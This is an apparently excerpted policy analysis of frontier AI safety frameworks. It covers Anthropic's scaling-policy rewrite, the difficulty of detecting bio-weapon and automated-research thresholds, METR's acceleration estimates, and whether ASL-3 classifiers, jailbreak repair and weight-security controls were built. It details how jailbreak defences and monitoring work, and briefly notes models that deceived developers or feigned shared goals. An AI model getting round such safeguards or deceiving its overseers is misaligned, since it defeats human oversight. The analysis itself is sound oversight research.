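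GovAI's analysts at first disliked the rewrite, then came to a more positive view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If Anthropic had kept the promise and later used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk. The analysts thought it better for Anthropic to admit in advance that it might not pause, and they valued the new reports, especially those on models that only Anthropic's staff use. Their main worry about other companies was that those companies might drop their own promises without publishing anything comparable. They also suggested commitments that Anthropic could still easily make alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

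Critics think the new policy leaves too much room for motivated reasoning. A LessWrong commenter, aysja, argues that if the prospect of a pause created pressure to understate risk, this is a reason to doubt Anthropic can govern itself. With the promise gone, the company is also free to release very unsafe models. Karnofsky replies that he meant psychological pressure, like people's reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives.

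He may be right that staff will write more candidly about danger when their conclusions can't force the company to stop. But candour reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Another commenter noticed that Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks, but that the policy doesn't require it to stop if they don't. Anthropic also grades its own Roadmap, and GovAI likens the arrangement to marking one's own homework. By October, METR was questioning the Risk Reports' methodology, a dispute that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers.

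Having an outsider judge whether a model has crossed a threshold could also reduce the pressure Karnofsky describes, because Anthropic's staff would have less power to avoid a pause by understating the danger. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement is therefore strong against triggers that a company assesses itself, but much weaker against triggers that a regulator assesses. His argument about inconclusive evidence applies to both, because a regulator would face the same ambiguous tests.

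The new policy gives outsiders more information than the old one and puts fewer limits on Anthropic. Which difference matters more depends partly on whether Anthropic would ever have kept its promise to pause. Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would nearly always find a reason to go ahead, and said he would publicly admit his mistake if it ever paused for a long time at real cost. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. So a company may pause without having promised to, but outsiders could not have relied on Anthropic to do so.

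## Can anyone tell when a capability threshold has been crossed?

A promise to pause at a threshold binds a company only if somebody can tell that a model has reached it. In 2023, supporters of capability thresholds expected careful testing to show when a model had reached one. Karnofsky later concluded that tests could stay inconclusive for a long time, which was one of his reasons for preferring public goals. Experience with testing models for biological weapons and automated research capabilities mostly supports his view of the tests, but it also shows that companies can act before the results are conclusive.

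### From a sentence to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) set its first weapons threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The definition contains no numbers, so before testing a model, someone has to decide who the attackers are, how they would proceed and which missing skill currently stops them. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had mapped this out. The policy required the full assessment only for models notably more capable than the last one assessed, meaning a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques.

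Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, partly by asking people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude. Those with Claude scored about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had used a rough model of expected harm to decide that a fivefold improvement would pose a significant extra risk and that anything up to 2.8-fold was acceptable. The capability threshold therefore relied on a risk estimate, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend. But a plan that scores 2.5 times as high isn't necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work.

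The score was acceptable, but Anthropic still tightened its safeguards for Opus 4 to its ASL-3 standard. Its policy required it to treat a model as having passed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The company had not determined that Opus 4 had the capability, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models.

OpenAI similarly rated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biology and chemistry in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets early-warning alerts below its Critical Capability Levels. An alert means that a later version might reach the level within months, so the company tests more often and speeds up work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an alert for cyberattacks in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did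 so for chemical and biological weapons.

None of these three companies established that its model had the capability described in the threshold. A trigger can still work if the company has to act whenever it can't rule that capability out.

### Why a pass tells testers so little

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model gives novices real help with a weapon. Dangerous models pass a set of biology questions 95 percent of the time, but harmless models also pass 70 percent of the time, because the questions are much easier than the real task. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 190 of those pass. Another 800 are harmless, and 560 of those pass. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is

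190 / (190 + 560) = 25 percent.

A pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20 to 25 percent. A failure lowers it to 4 percent, since only 10 of the 250 models that fail are dangerous. The questions are therefore good for ruling the capability out, but they stop being useful for this once nearly every new model passes them.

Adding more questions of the same kind would help little. A second set with the same error rates would raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 25 to at most 31 percent, and probably less, because a harmless model that passes one set is likely to pass the other. A harder test would help much more. If dangerous models pass it 80 percent of the time and harmless ones 10 percent, a pass would raise the probability to 73 percent and a failure would lower it to 7 percent.

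A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers drew out its best performance. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated the model's abilities was low. If weak testing made dangerous models fail the question set 20 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, a model that failed would still have a 14 percent chance of being dangerous.

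How much evidence a company needs depends on what it would do in response. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of expected damage, and either safeguards or a pause would prevent it. Safeguards that cost $50 million are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5 percent, while a pause that costs $500 million is worthwhile only above 50 percent. At 25 percent, the company should add the safeguards but not pause. The figures are invented, but they show why inconclusive tests were enough to justify ASL-3 safeguards and would not have been enough for a long halt. Inconclusive tests are also unlikely to persuade a competitor or a government. Anthropic conceded in 2026 that its own uncertainty had left it with a weak case for action by the rest of the industry.

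### What happened in the laboratory

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, meaning one with real laboratory work. This was probably the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

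Only 5.2 percent of people with AI models completed the workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. With groups this size, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if models more than tripled a 6.6 percent success rate.

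Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one coding task, the average score was 0.78 with a model and 0.17 without. The only exception was a test of long written answers about virology, where both groups scored about the same. The laboratory results suggest that the models probably had not reached the threshold, although the computer-based results alone might suggest that they had. The laboratory trial is closer to what the threshold describes, because an attacker has to carry out the procedure as well as answer questions about it.

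Anthropic called the laboratory evidence ambiguous and pointed out that such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. A trial that finds last year's model below the threshold therefore doesn't show that this year's model is also below it. The trial can still show how scores on quick tests relate to success in a laboratory, which would make the next model's scores on those tests more informative.

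### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has found it even harder to define the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research.

| Date | Threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth in effective compute |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds, with stronger security for the second |
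| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one; no threshold for the entry-level researcher |
| April 2026 | A clarification that this means doubling the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's models could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or the company observes or expects progress to double |

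The July version requires the rate to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. In February the company was judging what one model could do, but the July version also covers how fast a series of models is improving, which no test of a single model can measure.

The April clarification makes a large difference. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth in a year instead of ninefold. If computing power still grows only threefold, as in the baseline year, algorithms must improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which means progressing three times as fast (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). That takes more than three times the labour, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which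 labour and experiments matter equally, so tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps tenfold. In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the overall pace by only about 20 percent.

METR's 2026 reviews show how hard it is to measure whether a capability threshold has been crossed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

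Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI below twofold, but the company was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just under two, and that it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

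METR also spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, where it had access to internal data and held about fifteen interviews with staff. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
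|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The threshold of two is close to the middle of METR's range, so no one can tell from the public figures whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to more complex work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that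 including unreleased internal models rules this out.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence about whether a developer has crossed a threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain even after seeing it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

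### Meeting a threshold by expecting to

On 9 November, Anthropic reported that it didn't think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

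Expectations should count because a company that waits for observed results could choose its safeguards a year late. Suppose that the pace of progress doubles on 1 January and the company measures it over the previous twelve months. In July the measured pace is only 1.5 times the old one. It reaches 2 at the end of December, when the models have made two years' progress at the old pace. Zinner reports that Anthropic had earlier told investors it had failed in the past to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

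But a forecast is much harder to check than a test result. Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its policy also doesn't specify how confident the company must be to "expect" a doubling, so an executive who thinks the chance is 40 percent could reasonably decide either way. A company can delay the finding by waiting for more data, or announce it early to appear responsible or impress investors.

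A company can refuse to release a model that fails a safety test, but if it expects a future model to be dangerous, it has to decide whether to restrict the current model, slow the training of the next one or only prepare safeguards. A commitment triggered by such a forecast therefore needs a response that applies to the whole research programme. The company could make its forecast easier to check, without revealing technical details, by publishing a probability, a date and the measurement that would prove it wrong.

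### Do the lines move?

Critics suspect that companies move thresholds when their models get close to them, and several of Anthropic's changes fit this suspicion. Its 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. In October 2024 Anthropic no longer thought this capability was dangerous enough to require them, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold, soon after reporting that it was getting harder to show that its models fell below that threshold. The same policy revision limited the threshold for known weapons to chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic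 damage.

Other decisions count against the charge. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in 2025 without proof that it had to. The July 2026 revision made the research threshold harder to meet, but the company still declared four months later that the threshold had been met. The April clarification was also reasonable, because wording about two years of AI progress in one year more naturally refers to progress than to productivity.

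In another post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a company to change a threshold or find a way to ignore the result if its model technically crosses the threshold but seems harmless. He also expects the company to treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it is technically below it. On this view, the company's general judgement of danger affects what happens more than the written threshold does.

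The burden that follows from declaring a threshold crossed explains the record better than a wish to avoid every threshold. Anthropic has described ASL-3 as feasible at a reasonable cost. By the time it declared the research threshold met, it had already removed the rule that could have forced it to pause after such a finding, whatever its competitors did. Both decisions show that the company will admit to reaching a threshold when the consequences are manageable, but not that it would do so if the consequence were a long pause.

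One proposed remedy is the retroactive if-then commitment. Companies would ask what commitments people would have written in 2020 and act as though those were in force. Someone in 2020 might well have called for a pause if an AI model appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done these things, or come close. Supporters of the idea conclude that development should stop until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have put them in place. They think a company should act when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it is unclear whether the system crossed each line.

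The argument is a useful check on people who get used to each new warning sign. But nobody wrote these commitments in 2020, so anyone reconstructing them now can pick thresholds that models have since crossed. People in 2020 might also have picked thresholds that turned out to be harmless to cross, just as OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 turned out to be unfounded. And requiring broad agreement among researchers before work resumes would make the pause very hard to end.

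Commitments that companies actually made avoid the problem of hindsight. Before loosening a threshold, a company could publish what the old version would require for its current models and keep following it for one more round of testing. Outsiders could then see whether the change corrected a mistake or avoided a burden. Following the old threshold a little longer would usually mean some delay if it was wrong, and would keep the company's safeguards in place if it was right.

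### Evidence that would settle the question

Supporters of binding triggers need to show that a test can identify a dangerous capability early enough, and clearly enough, for people with different interests to accept the result. For biology, the best evidence would be a series of laboratory trials that repeated the same tasks with successive models, alongside the quick tests. Each trial would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as the 2025 trial had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6 percent success rate. If quick-test scores reliably predicted laboratory results, developers could use them to rule a capability in as well as out. If people with much stronger models still did no better than people with only the internet, the case for the current biological thresholds would be weaker.

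Anthropic's forecast about automated research can be checked in late 2027. If the pace of progress is still double the old rate then, and extra computing power or staff can't explain the increase, the November determination will look like a timely warning, but if the pace has fallen back, it will look like a false alarm. The check could become harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

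Whether evaluators agree would matter as much as whether they are accurate. To measure this, several independent groups could review the same unredacted evidence and record their verdicts before the company announces its own. If they mostly agreed, a regulator could attach a mandatory pause to the threshold. If they split as METR's and Anthropic's researchers did, a rule that requires proof of danger would seldom take effect, and one that applies whenever nobody can rule out the danger would cover almost every new model.

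## Have developers put in place the safeguards they promised?

Once a developer treats a model as dangerous, it must put in place the safeguards it promised. By mid-2026 the leading developers had added many safeguards, but they had published little about how well these work, and outsiders had checked only parts of them. Breaking a promise still in force is a breach, but the frameworks allow developers to revise a promise beforehand. If the promise was vague, a developer can also keep it without doing what the people relying on it expected.

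### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic promised that any model under its ASL-3 standard would have defences against misuse that withstand persistent attempts to get round them, and security that stops most attackers from stealing the model's weights. In October 2024 it published a non-binding plan for the misuse defences, with four layers: different access rules for different users, classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and quick repairs when someone finds a jailbreak. The company had built all four by the time it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

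The classifiers are language models that read both the user's messages and Claude's answers, and can block an answer. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, then generated artificial conversations of each kind. Anthropic doesn't try to hide isolated facts, such as the formula for sarin. Experts had told the company that an attacker would need repeated help over a long time, so it concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks. Anthropic describes the most worrying of these as drawing out detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. The company aims to repair its defences within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak. If a weapons project took six months and each jailbreak worked for two weeks, the attacker would need 13 of them.

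Anthropic's tests suggested that the classifiers could substantially reduce successful jailbreaks with a moderate amount of extra computing, but the report gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how large the reduction was. Testers, including outside hackers whom Anthropic paid, found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company says it identified fixes. At first the classifiers dealt only with biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

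Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights. In a hypothetical case, thieves copying two terabytes would need about 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second but 23 days at a megabyte per second, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its actual limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until theft became very difficult.

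| What ASL-3 called for | What Anthropic reported in May 2025 | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Tests showing that attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help | Classifiers for biological weapons, backed by later checks on conversations | Anthropic's own testers and invited hackers |
| Prompt repair of jailbreaks | A procedure that aims for days to weeks | Anthropic |
| Protection of weights against most attackers | More than 100 new controls, including a second person's approval for access to weights | Outside auditors, who reviewed an early design and suggested improvements |
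| An expected 5–10% of employees working on security | 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles | Anthropic |

Anthropic made the final judgement itself. Its policy provided for outside reviews about once a year, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that these covered only whether the company had followed its procedures.

On 14 May 2025, shortly before the release, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard. The exclusion covered any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. These are the employees best placed to steal a model. The old wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The rule requiring a second person's approval still makes it harder for an insider to act alone, so the change may have reduced what Anthropic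 had to prove more than what it did to protect the weights. The change was a revision, because Anthropic made it before putting a model under the standard. Only the company's internal security assessments could show whether it would have failed to meet the old wording.

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised Anthropic for changing an earlier commitment. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken any commitment, since it had applied ASL-3 only as a precaution. Acting early was good for safety, but it left outsiders less sure which promises applied to the model.

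The breaches Anthropic has acknowledged are small. In the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days late. It also replaced some of the specified autonomy tests without updating the policy, although the old wording arguably required an update. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

### OpenAI's safeguards for "High" models

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model rated High, and to have suitable security while it develops one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The promise took effect for biology with the release of ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and for cybersecurity in February 2026.

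For such a model, OpenAI's staff compile a Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the measures against each, how well those measures performed in tests and what risk remains. Outsiders would need the same information to judge whether OpenAI had kept its promise. For major releases, the company commits to telling the public what it tested, how capable the model was and why OpenAI released it. It also publishes regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted. These are evidence that it monitors its users, but nobody can tell from them how much misuse it misses.

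The promise to act before deployment may also not cover use inside the company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, based its *AI Safety Index* (2026) partly on a survey of the companies. OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If the model was rated High, whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on which safeguards were already running and whether wide internal use counts as deployment.

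Three months before it rated ChatGPT agent High, OpenAI had loosened the framework in several ways:

- It dropped the Low and Medium ratings, explaining that they had played no part in its actual work.
- It no longer tracked persuasion, for which it had rated an earlier model, o1, Medium.
- It removed a programme for identifying new kinds of risk.
- It allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to less careful rivals. It must acknowledge this publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than theirs and not increase the overall risk of severe harm.

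The last of these revisions matters most for safeguards, because it allows OpenAI to weaken a measure it had promised without breaking the framework.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenAI had never firmly promised any particular safeguard. They classified each of the framework's provisions by how strongly it pushes someone to act, from allowing an action to demanding it. Of the 24 kinds of AI risk on the list they used, the framework requested some evaluation for three and demanded it for none. It also encouraged OpenAI to release models with Medium capabilities without extra safeguards.

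Coggins and colleagues find that OpenAI's framework demands nothing, largely because their method treats it as only a PDF file that the chief executive can disregard, which is true of any voluntary policy. The point about Medium models is also weaker than it sounds, since OpenAI had released o1 with Medium ratings before the revision. Their account of who holds power is more useful. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides how much money and staff the work gets, and can make decisions without the group. Stelling and colleagues nevertheless gave OpenAI 90 percent for having this group and 90 percent for board oversight, because the board can reverse a decision. Both assessments are fair, since OpenAI has better procedures for objecting to a release than most developers have, but none of them forces the company to install a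 given safeguard.

### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model weeks later. Critics, including a group of British parliamentarians, accused it of breaking the transparency promise it made at the Seoul summit. Google described the early release as experimental and said it was meeting its commitments.

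Calling the model "experimental" is a poor defence, since someone planning an attack could still use it. But the Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, and Stelling and colleagues note that Google's own framework contained no commitment to publish test results. The delay therefore looks more like a result of vague wording than a clear breach. It doesn't show that any safeguard was missing, but outsiders had no way to check while people were already using the model.

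Later in 2025 Google DeepMind made its framework vaguer still. It had promised to update its safety arguments through further attacks on its own systems and revised threat models, but now said it "may" update them if monitoring made this necessary. One threshold for automated research had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, which the new version replaced with a reference to "historical rates". The company also removed the names of the three internal bodies overseeing the framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify a public document while improving what it does in private. Unless the company publishes its reasons for each change, outsiders can't tell whether it is doing this or weakening its commitments.

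The April 2026 version is more specific about security. It recommends one of three levels of protection for model weights, depending on the capability, with the strictest for models that could automate AI research. The expert panel behind the 2026 index called this mapping sound, but found that Google DeepMind had no formal audit and that it was unclear who could halt a release independently of the executives.

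### xAI and Meta

Of the companies with a framework, xAI has most clearly broken a commitment. In a draft framework published in February 2025, it promised to share the results of its safety tests. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 that July without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. The February framework was the only version available to readers, though xAI could answer that it was still a draft.

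In August xAI published the final version, which left out specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4 had already exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so. The final version does set numerical limits for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control. It lists safety training and filters, but doesn't specify which of these xAI will strengthen if a model exceeds a limit, or whether xAI will withhold the model.

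The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI and Meta with meaningful steps towards structured frameworks. By July 2026, xAI's overall grade had fallen from D to F, while Meta's had risen from D to D+.

Meta lowered its risk rating for the Muse Spark models after checking their safeguards, which is the order its framework requires, but it made the assessment itself. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta doesn't disclose its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, has no way of auditing the framework and gives its board no power over deployment decisions. Meta's published process seems to have worked as promised, but outsiders can't tell whether the biological safeguards were strong enough to justify the lower rating.

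### Signatories without a framework

Some companies never promised particular safeguards. According to METR, twenty had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025, and twelve had published a framework. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had signed but not published one. It still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute published its index in July 2026, nor did Mistral, the leading European developer, have one. The Seoul commitments included publishing a framework, so this failure is easier to establish than one that depends on how a promise was worded.

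DeepSeek and Alibaba hadn't signed in Seoul, so they didn't break that promise. Along with Z.ai, they signed a set of Chinese commitments that asks companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risk throughout a model's life. One of the institute's reviewers called the commitments signed by companies without frameworks "generic". The Chinese commitments let each company define its own baseline, so it would be hard to show that any company had broken them.

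### What the independent scorings measure

Three organisations have compared developers' frameworks. METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks included each kind of commitment. All twelve described safeguards for released models, and eleven described security for model weights. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven covered drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests. The count does not distinguish firm promises from loose ones. For example, it includes xAI among the nine with conditions for halting deployment, although the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its release decisions.

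Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure how specific and firm the promises were. They scored the same twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked the scores for consistency. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". The median score was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most could improve a lot by copying their rivals.

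For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table gives the grades for safety frameworks, which four of the indicators cover.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, overall score (2025) | Future of Life Institute, grade for frameworks (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
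| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | No framework to score | D− |
| Alibaba | No framework to score | D− |
| DeepSeek | No framework to score | F |
| Mistral | No framework to score | F |

Anthropic ranked first in both assessments, but they covered different versions of its framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the one that still contained its promise to pause, and the institute's experts graded the 2026 rewrite. Both assessments involve a lot of judgement. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent, and one of the study's authors also led the work on the benchmark behind the criteria. The institute's experts chose their own weights for the indicators. Although answering the institute's survey doesn't make a model safer, companies get credit for it in the institute's wider index.

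Stelling and colleagues scored only the text, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent doesn't measure how many of its promises it kept. A company could score well without building the safeguards it promised, and one that built good safeguards could score badly if it described them only briefly. Stelling and colleagues also didn't judge whether a promised safeguard would work.

### Which safeguards would exist anyway?

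A commitment deserves credit only for safeguards that the developer would otherwise have left out, built later or made weaker. Much of Anthropic's security work probably fails that test. Anthropic says many of its new controls, including hardware keys, central logging and software that blocks unapproved programs, follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations. A company also has a commercial reason to protect its weights, since a thief could sell them to a competitor. Stelling and colleagues found that the best security provisions in developers' frameworks would together score 74 percent, against 40 percent for the best provisions against misuse, perhaps because developers could borrow from established cybersecurity.

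The limits on outgoing data are more likely to be a result of the policy, because Anthropic regards them as more unusual and experimental. So are the classifiers, because they use computing power, sometimes block legitimate work and protect mainly people who aren't customers. Concern about reputation or lawsuits might have led Anthropic to build something similar without the policy, but probably later or with less effort. Karnofsky's account from inside the company supports this. He says the policy made many teams work on jailbreaks, though he helped to design such policies.

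The timing of Anthropic's preparations is further evidence. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next model before it knew whether the model would need them. It wanted the protections ready in advance and time to improve them. Its security staff also made up 5.2 percent of employees, just above the bottom of the range it had set, which was 5 percent. At a company of 1,000 people, that is a difference of two employees. This could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if managers were hiring to meet a target.

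Companies without frameworks provide a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had some arrangements for responding to incidents and managing threats from its internal use of AI, and that Alibaba's model team and a separate security team both did safety work. It attributed their grades largely to Chinese regulation. So a developer can have safeguards without an if-then commitment, particularly where the law requires them. The institute doesn't report that either company has defences comparable to Anthropic's against weapons advice. But these companies also differ from Anthropic in their models, customers and laws, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a commitment.

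### Records that would settle the matter

To find out whether a developer kept its promise, an outsider would first need to know when staff began using each model, when the company concluded that the model might have crossed a threshold, and when each safeguard started working. These dates would show whether OpenAI staff used High models widely before the safeguards were ready. For Anthropic, the most useful document would be its last security assessment before 14 May 2025, because it would show whether the company could have met the standard it was about to narrow.

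The outsider would also need to know how well the safeguards work. Independent testers could attack the same model with and without its classifiers, then publish the success rates and how many hours each jailbreak took. For security, they could report whether hired attackers managed to copy the model's weights. The testers would need to be free to publish bad results, but Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

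Some access of this kind already exists. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and studied how they were monitored. That work dealt largely with the danger of AI agents acting on their own inside the companies, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's defences stop a determined user from getting weapons advice.

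Determining whether developers would have added these safeguards without their commitments would require documents from before each commitment, such as security budgets, hiring plans and product schedules. Anthropic's policy would deserve little credit for the classifiers if the company had already budgeted for them before September 2023, but much more if managers approved the money only after staff pointed to the policy.

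Regulators may obtain some of these records. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic now publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy, so breaking a promise in the scaling policy might not violate the law. The fines also give developers a reason to weaken the wording of their commitments, for example by replacing "will" with "may".

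## What set off the delays and pauses of 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly held work back in 2026 until they had better safeguards. A written capability threshold clearly mattered in only one of three notable cases, OpenAI's halt to work on its Astra model in August. By then, a security incident had already stopped some of the company's research. Anthropic limited access to one model in April and paused the release of others in November, but no written trigger required either step.

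### Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not offer to the general public. The model could find previously unknown security flaws, called zero-days, in major operating systems and web browsers, and could exploit them without human help. Because criminals could use it to break into software, Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work such as repairing their products. Fortune (2026) names nine companies that took part, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and reports that about 40 other organisations got access.

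Anthropic's policy did not require any of this. In the model's system card, which reports its test results, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This fits the policy, since none of its four thresholds covers cyberattacks. Anthropic promises to delay only at the automated-research threshold, and it judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed that threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The company also concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

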